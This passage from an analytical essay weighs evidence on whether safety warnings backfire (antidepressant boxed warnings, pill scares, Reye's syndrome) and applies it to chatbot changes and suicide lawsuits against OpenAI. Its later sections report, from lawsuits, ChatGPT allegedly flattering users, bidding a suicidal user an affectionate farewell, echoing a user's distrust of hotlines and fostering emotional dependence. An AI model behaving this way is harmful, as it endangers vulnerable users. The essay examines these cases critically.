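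The analyses of national figures also had no comparison group that the warnings hadn't affected. Older adults couldn't serve as one because fewer of them were being treated too, and their suicide rates followed different trends. The national figures show that youth suicide stopped falling in the early 2000s and later rose, but they are therefore much weaker evidence that the warnings caused this.

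### Searching for the turning point

In an interrupted time series, the researcher chooses the date of the interruption. If the trend turned two or three years earlier, the model may still show a significant change at the chosen date, because the later points lie above the line fitted to the earlier ones. Changepoint analysis avoids this by estimating the dates from the data. The software tries many ways of dividing the series into stretches, fits a line or an average to each stretch, and looks for the division that fits best without too many breaks. A Bayesian version estimates the probability of a change in each year.

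Plöderl and Hengartner, in *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants*, ran several such analyses on US suicide rates from 1981 to 2019. None of the methods reliably found a break at the time of the warnings. One analysis placed the adolescent reversal in 2007, about three years after the boxed warning, and the young adult reversal in 2001, two years before the FDA's first statement. The Bayesian analysis put the probability of a change in the adolescent rate in 2004–2005 below 10%.

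Plöderl and Hengartner expected any break among young adults to come in 2006–2007, when the FDA decided to extend the boxed warning to them. That may have been too late, since young adults' antidepressant use had already dropped with the first wave of publicity. But the study's main analyses found no break for this group in 2004 or 2005 either.

Plöderl and Hengartner's failure to find a break does not show that the warnings had no effect. Their methods often disagreed about the dates, which suggests that yearly suicide rates are too noisy for this kind of search. They also did not test whether the methods could detect a jump the size of Lu's estimate, 0.49 per 100,000, which would mean about 210 more adolescent deaths a year. They concede that they can't rule out harm, and conclude that any effect was probably too small to distinguish from chance.

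They also argue that a warning could raise suicides only by leaving sick people untreated, yet antidepressant use among adolescents began to rise again around 2007, and suicides rose with it. *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides* (Spielmans and Parry, 2021) uses a similar argument, based on the recovery in youth prescribing by 2009. This is evidence against blaming missing prescriptions for the long rise in suicides during the 2010s. It is weaker evidence about 2004–2006, when use was down. It also doesn't rule out harm through lost diagnoses and therapy, which Lu and colleagues think caused most of the warnings' damage. They cite surveys in which 60–70% of depressed young people received no mental health treatment.

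Some of the sharpest criticism of these studies came from within the FDA. Marc Stone, who had led the published version of the agency's analysis of adult trials, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014 that the evidence should dispel any serious concern about the warnings. He feared that further searching would lead to "reinforcing concerns about something that did not happen," as quoted in Mad in America's *Suicide Warnings on Antidepressants Debated in NEJM*. Researchers have thousands of places, periods and outcomes to choose from, so somebody will always find an increase. According to Plöderl and Hengartner, Stone wrote in a 2018 article that the choices behind these studies were largely arbitrary, including when the warnings should have taken effect, which years to include and what to count. He also suggested that prescribing might have fallen partly because drug companies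 were advertising less.

Stone was defending his own employer's decision, but readers can check his argument about choices without trusting him. Lu's group and Plöderl and Hengartner started from the same death records and reached different answers, mainly because they handled the date of the break differently.

### A failed forecast and the evidence from abroad

A 2007 article by Robert Gibbons and colleagues popularized the claim that the warnings backfired. They reported that suicides among young Americans rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004, the largest one-year increase since records began in 1979, and linked the rise to falling prescriptions. Because prescriptions for children under 15 had fallen by about 17%, they also predicted 44 more suicides in that age group in 2005 than in 2003.

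The expected increase did not occur; Spielmans and colleagues report that the 2005 figures were not substantially above those for 2003. Gibbons acknowledged the error, but replied that what mattered was whether the most severely ill children were still being treated, which the overall prescribing rate could not show. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to his original argument, which relied on that rate.

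It is also unclear whether prescriptions fell before suicides rose. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, say that prescriptions did not fall significantly until 2005, after the suicides had risen. If they are right, the rise came before its supposed cause. Nemeroff and colleagues dated the fall to the first half of 2004, which would make a causal link possible, but a single year's change in a rare event is still poor evidence.

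Gibbons and colleagues also pointed to the Netherlands, where youth suicides rose from 34 in 2003 to 51 in 2005 as prescribing fell. Numbers this small can jump without any change in treatment. In Sweden, for example, suicides among 10- to 19-year-olds rose from 29 in 1998 to 46 in 1999, well before any warning. Katz and colleagues found significantly more youth suicides in Manitoba after Canada's warning. But Aboriginal youth accounted for about three-quarters or more of the deaths in 2003–2005, and Spielmans and colleagues doubt that many of them had been taking antidepressants.

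Britain provides a stronger test of whether losing antidepressants led quickly to many deaths, because prescribing fell further there. Wheeler and colleagues (2009) found that antidepressant prescriptions for young people dropped by 40–50% between 2003 and 2005. Suicides among 12- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales had been declining since 1993 and continued to decline without a break. Hospital admissions for self-harm in England also followed their earlier trends.

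However, the British suicide data end in 2005, so they can't show a slower effect. British doctors may also have kept treating depressed patients in other ways. If so, the data reflect the loss of the drugs but not the broader loss of care that happened in the United States.

Comparisons over longer periods seem to favor the other side, but they are no more reliable. Whitely and colleagues found that between 2008 and 2018, antidepressant use per person among young Australians rose by about 66% and suicide by about 49%. In the 1990s, researchers saw prescriptions rise while suicides fell, and some credited the drugs. Spielmans and colleagues argue that anyone who accepted the earlier pattern as proof of benefit should accept the later one as a sign of harm. They consider both patterns weak evidence, because worsening mental health could increase both prescriptions and suicides.

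### What the 2024 review concluded about harm

In their systematic review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues reported that care for depression had shrunk and that marked increases in psychotropic poisonings and suicide deaths had followed. They called for a reevaluation of the boxed warning's risks and benefits.

The review's rules, which cut 34 studies to 11, exclude comparisons that ignore an existing trend, but they don't solve the problems that matter most for suicide. A study can meet the rules and still count poisonings that were not suicide attempts, or assume that a decline would have continued when it was about to end. The review's conclusion on harm adds no independent support, because Soumerai and Lu worked on both the review and the studies of poisonings and national deaths. The review has considerably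 stronger evidence that people received less care than that more people died.

### Why the two counts cannot be subtracted

Simple arithmetic doesn't settle the dispute, though it appears to favor the warnings. By late 2006, about 700 fewer adolescents per 100,000 were using antidepressants than expected from the earlier trend. In the FDA's pooled trials, the drugs added about 2 cases of suicidality per 100 patients, so 700 fewer users would mean 14 fewer cases. Lu and colleagues found 2 more poisonings per 100,000, and subtracting those leaves a net reduction of 12.

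The calculation is wrong for several reasons, the most basic of which is double counting. The poisoning figure covers everyone in the health plans, so it already reflects any poisonings that patients avoided by not taking the drugs. The 2 is therefore a net change, and subtracting it from the expected benefit counts part of that benefit twice.

The events also differ, since most of the 14 would be suicidal thoughts, while each of the 2 is a poisoning that sent someone to a hospital. One such poisoning could matter more than many episodes of suicidal thinking, or less if it was accidental.

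The trial rate may not apply to these 700 people either. It describes patients in their first weeks on a drug, most of them from trials that excluded anyone actively suicidal. The 700 would have included long-term users and sicker patients, who might have benefited more from treatment.

Finally, the true number of attempts is very uncertain because poisonings are only a proxy. With the American predictive value and a sensitivity of 40%, 2 more poisonings would correspond to about 3 more attempts that reached a hospital. Lu and colleagues note that only about a third of attempts receive medical treatment, so the total could be around 10. If the extra poisonings came from recreational drug use, the total could be zero. None of these figures includes the depression that treatment would have relieved.

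### Studies of individual patients

Studies that follow individual patients avoid some of these problems, because researchers know who took a drug and who later attempted suicide. The main difficulty with these studies is confounding by indication, which means that doctors give antidepressants to sicker patients, who are more likely to attempt suicide with or without the drugs.

Olfson, Marcus and Shaffer tried to reduce this problem by studying only young people who had been hospitalized for depression. They matched 263 who attempted suicide with 1,241 who did not. According to Spielmans and colleagues, the odds of an attempt were 52% higher among those on antidepressants. The study also linked the drugs to deaths, but there were only eight deaths, far too few for a useful estimate.

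A newer approach, target trial emulation, uses health records to imitate the experiment that researchers would have liked to run. *Effect of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor treatment following diagnosis of depression* (Lagerberg, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) did this with records from Stockholm County. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) are the most common type of antidepressant. The researchers identified 162,267 people aged 6 to 59 who were diagnosed with depression after at least a year without antidepressants. They compared those who started an SSRI within 28 days with those who did not, and weighted the data so that the two groups resembled each other in age, income, other illnesses, past suicide attempts and other recorded traits. For the next 12 weeks they counted suicides and hospital visits for suicide attempts.

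An estimated 2.3% of patients aged 6 to 17 who started an SSRI engaged in suicidal behavior, compared with 0.8% of those who did not start one. Their risk was 2.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.9). The risk was about 1.6 times as high among those aged 18 to 24, and there was no evidence of an effect from age 25 on. The increase of 1.5 percentage points in the youngest group is close to the 2 points in the FDA's trials, but it excludes suicidal thoughts, which made up most of the trial events.

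That agreement supports the FDA's original concern, but the imitation is imperfect. Only about one in six of the children started an SSRI, and doctors may have chosen those children because of warning signs that were not in the records. If so, the estimate is too high. Lagerberg and colleagues ask for studies with more information about the patients.

Other reviews are more favorable to the drugs. Dawson and Pies examined 13 studies, most of them patient-level, and concluded in October 2026 that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicide among younger people. This is compatible with the Swedish result, because deaths are much rarer than attempts, and a drug could raise attempts without a detectable rise in deaths. Meta-analyses of trials also conflict. *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents* cites one by Hetrick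 and colleagues in which newer antidepressants raised suicide-related outcomes in the young by 58%, and several others that found no significant increase for most of the drugs.

Even if these studies showed exactly how the drugs affect suicide risk, they would not settle whether the warnings did harm, because they leave out people who never received a diagnosis. The drugs may raise the risk of suicide attempts in the first weeks of treatment, and the warnings may also have discouraged young people from seeking care when therapy or monitoring would have helped them.

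### Where regulators stand

Regulators have kept their warnings, and Britain is making its own more prominent. On October 15, 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK's drug regulator, announced that the leaflets packed with antidepressants would carry a new boxed warning directing patients to information about suicidal thoughts and behavior. The agency also expects manufacturers to add a card in or on the medicine box explaining when and how to get help. A separate leaflet on benefits and risks, intended for patients' first appointment about antidepressants, will follow in 2027.

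MHRA (2026) presents the change as a clarification. The agency's chief safety officer, Alison Cave, said the aim was "not to discourage use," that benefits outweigh risks for the vast majority of patients, and that nobody should stop taking the drugs without speaking to a health professional. The FDA had not meant to discourage treatment either, so the effect of the British wording will depend partly on how much of it reaches patients through the news.

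The boxed warning was still in force in the United States in October 2026, according to Dawson and Pies. They also corrected the US health secretary, who had told Congress that the box warns of homicidal as well as suicidal behavior. Critics still want the warning softened. In Psychiatric News' *Youth Suicides Increased After FDA Required Antidepressant Warnings* (2020), Soumerai proposed moving the information out of the box but leaving it on the label. Jeffrey Strawn, a child psychiatrist quoted in the University of Cincinnati's *Should the FDA reconsider antidepressant boxed warnings?*, called the boxed warnings harmful because they had made doctors less comfortable prescribing antidepressants. Spielmans and colleagues want to keep the box because it is based on placebo-controlled trials, whereas the case against it relies on population trends.

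## When public safety alarms do harm and when they save lives

The antidepressant warnings are hard to judge partly because untreated depression leaves few records. Other public alarms affected outcomes that governments count closely, such as births, abortions and road deaths. Researchers tend to study alarms with striking results, so these cases can't show how often alarms backfire, but they help explain why some do.

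### Two alarms that did harm

On October 19, 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills, which contain newer hormones, doubled the risk of blood clots in the veins compared with older pills. Officials advised women to finish their current course and seek medical advice. Laurance (1997) reported in the *Independent* that thousands of women stopped taking the pill anyway. A study from the national statistics office estimated that this led to 30,000 more conceptions and 10,000 more abortions than expected.

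*Health Information and Health Outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) supports the claim that the warning caused the rise. The researchers compared the months before and after October 1995 with the same months a year earlier to remove ordinary seasonal patterns. Over the five months after the warning, conceptions rose by 7.4% (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 10.7%) and abortions by 9.5% (4.2% to 15.1%). They found no comparable jump after October in 1993, 1996 or 1997. This evidence is much stronger than any linking the antidepressant warnings to suicides, because the change was abrupt and Britain registers nearly every birth.

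*The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997), however, found in prescription records that women on the pill at the time of the scare were no more likely to be without a prescription six months later than pill users a year earlier. Most of the change was a switch from newer pills to older ones. But these records don't show whether a woman stopped for a few weeks or made a mistake while switching, and either can lead to pregnancy. Much of the harm may have come from a short, badly managed transition.

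The committee was right that third-generation pills carried a higher risk of clots. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the risk, but a more careful analysis of British medical records found that it was real. The Guttmacher Institute reports that women on third-generation pills had 37 to 41 clots per 100,000 a year, compared with 20 to 23 for women on older pills. In the four years after the scare, 35 pill users in those records developed clots, nine fewer than the researchers would have expected if women had not switched. HealthDay's *Venous Thromboembolism Risk Higher for Certain Hormonal Contraceptives* (2025) reports that Danish data covering 1.4 million women also show the highest clot rates among users of third-generation pills.

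By a rough calculation, the warning may have reduced clots overall within a year. Critics pointed out that pregnancy carries about twice the clot risk of third-generation pills, and on that basis 30,000 extra pregnancies would have caused roughly 24 clots. But third-generation pills fell from 63% of pill use to 18%, while perhaps one pill user in 20 stopped altogether, so about nine women switched to other pills for each one who stopped. If the extra pregnancies came from at least 30,000 women who had stopped, at least 270,000 switched, and they avoided about 45 clots a year. The harm was mainly the unplanned pregnancies, which most affected younger women and those in the poorest areas.

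The second case involved no official warning. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, tested whether some of them drove instead and died on the road. Air travel was 20% lower in October 2001 than a year earlier. Traffic on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long trips, was 5.2% higher in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier, compared with growth of 1% before the attacks. Fatal crashes then exceeded their usual level every month for a year. Gigerenzer estimated 1,505 extra crashes and 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

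The estimate is less certain than it looks. There are normally 2,500 to 3,500 fatal crashes a month, so 1,505 more in a year is an increase of about 4%. Total driving grew only about 2 percentage points faster than usual, which at the average risk per mile would account for only about half of the extra crashes. The rest may reflect riskier trips, worse driving by people under stress, or causes unrelated to the attacks. A critique of Gigerenzer's earlier, three-month analysis, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, argues that his design could not test the claim. National totals don't show whether the people who gave up flying were the ones who crashed. Gigerenzer acknowledges that this kind of study can't rule out every other explanation.

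Spain reacted differently after bombers attacked commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004. Train travel fell for two months, but road traffic and fatal highway accidents also fell. Gigerenzer suggests that Spaniards relied less on cars, had better public transport and were more used to terrorism. Fear of trains did not cause more deaths there, because people did not switch to something more dangerous.

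### Two alarms that worked

Reye's syndrome is a rare illness that affects the brain, usually in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. It once killed up to a third of patients. Between 1980 and 1982, three American studies found that children with the syndrome were more likely than others to have taken aspirin. News coverage surged in 1982, when the surgeon general issued an advisory, but the FDA did not require a warning label until 1986. Reported cases fell from 555 in 1980 to fewer than 37 a year from 1987 on, according to CDC (1999).

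Most of that decline came before the label. In *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use*, Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn (1992) found that the syndrome became less common as newspaper, magazine and medical reports multiplied. They credit the press with much of the success. Soumerai later became a leading critic of the antidepressant warnings, but this earlier work shows that he does not object to public alarms in general.

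Parents could switch from aspirin to acetaminophen (Tylenol), which was as cheap and easy to buy. By 1986, 91% of pediatricians in one survey no longer recommended aspirin for children with fever or pain. Doctors' aspirin prescriptions for adults did not fall significantly, so the alarm mostly affected the children it was about.

BMJ Best Practice lists other possible reasons for the decline, including earlier overdiagnosis, better testing and less influenza. The 1980 figure was also a peak. But cases fell by more than 85% even from 250 a year, the low end of the range in the first years of monitoring. If 20% to 30% of patients died, that means roughly 40 to 65 fewer deaths a year, though reduced aspirin use may not account for all of them.

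The Committee on the Care of Children, a pediatricians' group that the aspirin industry financed, told the government in 1983 that its campaign to warn people about aspirin would cause "needless panic" and fatal overdoses of other medicines. Under pressure from the group, the health secretary kept about half a million pamphlets out of supermarkets. People can sincerely believe that a warning will do harm and be wrong, and a company that profits from the product has a reason to argue that it will, whether or not that is true.

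The French pill scare of 2012 concerned much the same hazard as the British one but seems to have turned out better. The French drug agency had begun publishing information about clot risks in November 2011, yet in 2012 almost half of the women on the pill were still taking the newer types. Then *Le Monde* reported that a young woman had sued a drug company after a stroke while on a third-generation pill. Use of the newer pills fell by 45% between 2012 and 2013, according to *Oral contraceptives* (2015), in the medical journal Prescrire. Hospital admissions for clots in the lungs fell by 11%, or 341 admissions, among women of childbearing age. The admission rate fell by only about 4% among older women and rose by about 4% among men of the same age.

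The French scare may have done harm too. In *A rise in births following contraceptive failure in France*, Bonnet, Blondel and Moreau (2021) found that the share of births following a contraceptive failure rose from 7.8% in 2010 to 10.0% in 2016. The shift between methods did not explain the increase, and they note that the recession may have made planned births unusually common in 2010. Abortions rose slightly in 2013 and then declined. The scare's effect on unplanned pregnancies is therefore uncertain, while the fall in clots was quick and matched the known risk.

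One woman's lawsuit had achieved what official information had not. Prescrire argues that people should ask why it took a media scare to improve public health, instead of blaming the press. A publicized chatbot death could also improve public health if it made a company look for a fault that its tests had missed.

Fear of causing a scare can also keep officials silent. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes how Isabel Gal, a British researcher, suspected in the 1960s that hormone pregnancy tests might harm the fetus. William Inman, a drug safety official, agreed privately that the tests were not essential, since safer alternatives existed. But the tests resembled contraceptive pills, and he worried that publicity would frighten women off the pill. His superiors advised silence. Whether or not the tests were harmful, women using them lost the chance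 to choose an alternative while the question was open.

### A warning the FDA took back

Some warnings stay in place without good evidence that the product is dangerous. When the FDA approved the weight-loss drugs Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound, their labels warned of suicidal thoughts and behavior. The warning was based on reports about older weight-loss medicines. Diabetes drugs in the same class carried no such warning.

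After receiving reports of suicidality among users, the FDA began a closer investigation in July 2023. Its first review found no link, but individual trials had recorded too few cases for a firm answer. The agency then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, about 24 times as many patients as in the trials behind the antidepressant warning. It also compared self-harm among 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either one of these drugs or another type of diabetes drug. Neither analysis found an increased risk. On January 13, 2026, the agency asked the manufacturers to remove the suicidality warning from these drugs (FDA, 2026).

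This reversal shows that a regulator can withdraw a warning when better evidence arrives. It doesn't undermine the boxed warning on antidepressants, which came from trials of antidepressants themselves. The FDA's announcement doesn't estimate how many patients the withdrawn warning had deterred from treatment, so the harm from keeping it for years remains unknown.

### Why vivid events carry so much weight

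The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It works well enough when memorable events are also common, but it can make flying seem more dangerous than driving, because a plane crash is easier to recall than thousands of separate car crashes. Sunstein (2005) adds in *Precautions against What?* that precautions create risks of their own, and that people tend to notice whichever risk comes to mind more easily. A call for caution after a death linked to a chatbot therefore doesn't settle what to do, since changing the chatbot and leaving it alone can both hurt someone.

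The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also describes probability neglect. When an outcome is frightening enough, people think about how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. British women heard, correctly, that the newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of clots. The increase was about 17 cases per 100,000 women a year, and a woman who knew that figure might have finished her course before deciding whether to stop. Sunstein (2001) concludes in *The Laws of Fear* that policy should follow statistical evidence because people make many mistakes about risk.

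These individual errors can spread through what Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call an availability cascade. People repeat a fear because others seem to believe it, or because doubting it in public would look callous. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall and therefore more believable, until officials feel they must act. Activists and companies can deliberately encourage this process. To limit the damage, Kuran and Sunstein propose shielding civil servants from sudden public demands and giving the public easy access to scientific information about risks.

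They also accept that such campaigns sometimes do good. In the aspirin campaign, which had many features of a cascade, consumer advocates spent years petitioning, suing and supplying the press with stories. A fear's rapid spread is not evidence that it is mistaken. A company facing headlines about a chatbot death has to examine the hazard itself and can't dismiss the concern as panic because it began with one family's story.

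### The conditions for backfire, applied to chatbots

An alarm can do net harm only if it leads people to give up something valuable. Women who stop taking the pill lose protection against pregnancy, and people who drive instead of flying the same distance take a greater risk. Children lost little when parents stopped giving them aspirin. An alarm about warm chatbots could do net harm if the warmth does people much good, but researchers are only beginning to measure its benefits.

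The effect of an alarm probably depends most on what people turn to instead. Acetaminophen served parents as well as aspirin had, but Americans who replaced flights with long drives took on more risk. When the antidepressant warnings reduced prescribing, many young people seem to have received no other treatment. A chatbot user who finds a newer version cold may adjust its warmth setting, call a friend, move to a competitor with weaker safeguards or talk to nobody. Some GPT-4o users began building their own versions. The same change could therefore help a user who has friends nearby and hurt one who does not.

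Alarms also do more harm when people outside the intended group react to them. By one estimate, about three in four of the people who went without antidepressants were adults whom no boxed warning covered. A company that makes its chatbot less warm for everyone immediately affects users outside the intended group, even if fear doesn't spread among them. A change that applied only to users showing signs of danger would be closer to the aspirin case, if the company could identify those users.

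Finally, losses can continue for years if nobody counts them, because missing data delays any correction. British statisticians reported the rise in abortions within two years because the country already kept records. No public register tracks how chatbot users fare after an update. Companies have usage records, but a user who stops logging in may have recovered, found another chatbot or become more isolated.

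### Where the comparison fails

A company can alter a chatbot overnight and can also undo the change. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update after about a week. Public fear takes longer to reverse. After a pill scare in the Netherlands in 1977, contraceptive use and the abortion rate took five years to return to their earlier levels, according to The Independent's *The risks of telling all*. Changing a chatbot's personality quietly might therefore do less lasting damage than a public warning, but users would be unable to prepare for the change or object to it.

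Doctors and pharmacists can reduce the harm an alarm does by suggesting a substitute, as they did with acetaminophen. Most chatbot users have no such adviser. If a new personality upsets them, they may turn for advice to the same chatbot that has just changed. The company would have to provide the guidance that a prescriber gives a patient, usually without knowing the user's history.

Evidence about drugs also stays useful longer than evidence about chatbots. A third-generation pill contains the same hormones in every packet, so Danish data from 2025 can help confirm a British warning from 1995. A company may replace a chatbot's model several times in a year, and a finding about one version may not apply to the next. The FDA could wait two and a half years for its review of the weight-loss drugs, but a chatbot company that waited that long might withdraw the product before finishing its study.

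Drug companies and chatbot companies also have different incentives. Drug companies profit when patients keep taking a drug, but a chatbot company can profit from a user's emotional attachment to the product itself. That gives it a reason to exaggerate the harm of making the chatbot less warm, much as the aspirin industry warned of panic. Lawsuits and bad publicity create the opposite incentive, because a company can be blamed for a death but rarely for small losses among users who never complain. Keeping an old version running also costs money, so withdrawing it can be cheaper as well as more cautious. A company's claim that a change would protect or hurt its users therefore needs evidence from outside the company.

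## Judging what a publicized chatbot death shows

After a publicized death, a company has to find out whether its chatbot behaved badly and whether that behavior contributed to the death. A transcript can often settle how the chatbot behaved, but it is much harder to establish whether the behavior contributed to the death. Most of what the public knows about either question comes from lawsuits that are still pending.

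### The lawsuits and what courts have decided

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT became his confidant and therapist. They also say OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have stopped dangerous conversations too, but chose not to.

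OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had not caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also said he had disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations* reports that OpenAI also raised a defense under Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

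Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025. Four were over the suicides of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). Their lawyers also blamed the way it remembered intimate details, imitated empathy and was available at all hours.

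The number of cases grew quickly in 2026. By June, a single California court had before it 18 suits by families of people who had died by suicide or attempted it, according to lawyers quoted in The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). By October, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, and British Columbia had sued it too, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Other companies face similar claims. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple's suit over their 13-year-old daughter's use of Google's chatbot Gemini.

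On October 14, 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. The states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent. They want court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT, along with penalties and damages (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). If they win, they will have shown that OpenAI misled consumers, but not necessarily that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

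OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and would keep improving them. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A small number of teenagers could still be spending hours a day on it, and they are the users most likely to be at risk.

The court decisions reported so far concern procedure. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) brought 12 of the suits together under one judge. In April, a federal judge declined to halt a suit over a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the judge considered only whether a related state case was a reason to stop.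 Neither decision addressed what caused the deaths. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### The deaths to expect if a chatbot has no effect

A base rate is how often an event happens in a population, regardless of the cause being studied. In the United States, about 14 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, or roughly 49,000 people. If a product had 100 million users and they died by suicide at that rate, 14,000 of them would die that way each year, about 270 a week, even if the product had no effect on anyone.

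The plaintiffs' lawyers told the Superior Court of California that ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. At the national rate, about 9,500 of them would die by suicide in a year. The true figure would almost certainly be in the thousands, but it could be well above or below 9,500 because users differ from the general population. Teenagers, for example, die by suicide less often than adults.

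A few dozen lawsuits are therefore almost no evidence of whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk overall. If it raised or lowered every American user's risk by 1%, there would be about 95 more or fewer deaths a year. The national total often changes by more than that from one year to the next, so neither effect would be visible in it.

The same reasoning applies to what people write before they die. Some people who are thinking about suicide will tell a chatbot, just as others write in a diary or search the web. Even a harmless chatbot would have had such conversations with users who later died. So if someone mentioned suicide to ChatGPT shortly before dying, that is weak evidence against the chatbot, and its replies matter far more.

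### What a transcript can reveal

Base rates don't excuse a particular reply, just as a nurse who gives the wrong drug can't defend the mistake by pointing out that some hospital patients die whatever the staff do. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes messages in which Zane Shamblin told ChatGPT that it was time to end his life, and it answered with an affectionate farewell and told him he had done well. That reply was dangerous whether or not it changed what he did next.

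Other transcripts may show a chatbot discouraging someone from seeking help. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times before her death in 2025, according to her mother's lawsuit. At first it referred her to a crisis hotline or emergency services. Her mother alleges that the chatbot later criticized her partner and, when she objected that hotlines didn't help, repeated this back to her. No human reviewer saw the conversations. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version she used was no longer available.

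If the suit is accurate, the chatbot was being sycophantic when it repeated her view of hotlines. It could have stayed just as warm while urging her to try another hotline, a doctor or a friend.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that parts of a model's safety training may degrade after many exchanges. A chatbot that passes a test of single questions can therefore still respond unsafely to someone who has been talking to it for hours. OpenAI's point about the 100 referrals in Adam Raine's case is limited in the same way, since the count doesn't show what the chatbot said between them.

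Both sides in a lawsuit have reason to quote selectively. The families choose the worst messages, and OpenAI says that a full reading of Adam's chats supports its account. Even a complete transcript can't show whether harmful replies are more common before a death, because that would require a comparison with the conversations of similar users who survived.

### Judging one case by the standards of drug safety

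Drug regulators regularly receive reports of patients who became ill or died after taking a medicine. Reviewers can't run a trial on one patient, so they ask a standard set of questions about timing, plausibility, other causes and recurrence. The table applies these questions to the 2025 death of Austin Gordon, who was 40. His mother sued OpenAI in January 2026, and his former partner, Megan Jones, spoke to Cole (2026) in *Tell Everyone*.

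| Criterion | What reviewers ask | Gordon's case |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the event follow the exposure after a credible interval? | He began using ChatGPT in early 2023. By late 2024, after the release of GPT-4o, they had nicknames for each other. He died by October 2025. |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible way for the exposure to cause the event? | ChatGPT told him that it loved him and encouraged him to keep coming back, which could have deepened his emotional reliance. |
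| Other causes | Could an illness, another drug or the person's circumstances explain it? | He had broken up with Jones that year and told ChatGPT that he was still in love with her. |
| Recurrence | Did the problem ease when the exposure stopped and return when it resumed? Have other people had it? | Nobody can test the first part after a death. Other lawsuits describe similar relationships with ChatGPT. |

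The evidence on timing is mixed. Gordon had used ChatGPT for more than two years, far longer than reviewers would expect for a sudden reaction, but the chatbot had changed during that time. When he told it in February 2024 that he loved it, as a test, it replied that it appreciated him. By 2025 it was saying that it loved him too. The relevant interval starts at that change, much as a reviewer would look at what happened after a doctor raised the dose.

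The quoted messages support a concern about reliance more than a concern about flattery. When Gordon wrote that he wanted to get back together with Jones, ChatGPT told him this was a bad idea for now, so it was not simply agreeing with him. But it also promised that he could keep talking to it whatever he did. OpenAI's current rules reject even milder expressions of attachment.

The break-up is an obvious alternative explanation, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from ChatGPT, because a person in distress may be more vulnerable to a bad reply. The same is true of Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI cites in its defense, and of bipolar disorder in the man whose suit Law360 describes in *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. The disorder can cause delusions by itself, but the man says ChatGPT made his worse.

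The World Health Organization's scheme for drug reports classifies a link as "possible" when the timing is reasonable but something else could also explain the event, and as "probable" when other explanations are unlikely. By that standard, the link between ChatGPT and Gordon's death is "possible". The evidence that ChatGPT behaved in a way OpenAI now considers unacceptable is much stronger.

The death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, might come closer to probable if his family's lawyers are right. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helps represent the family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. It alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. But teenagers often hide their distress, and this account comes only from the family's side.

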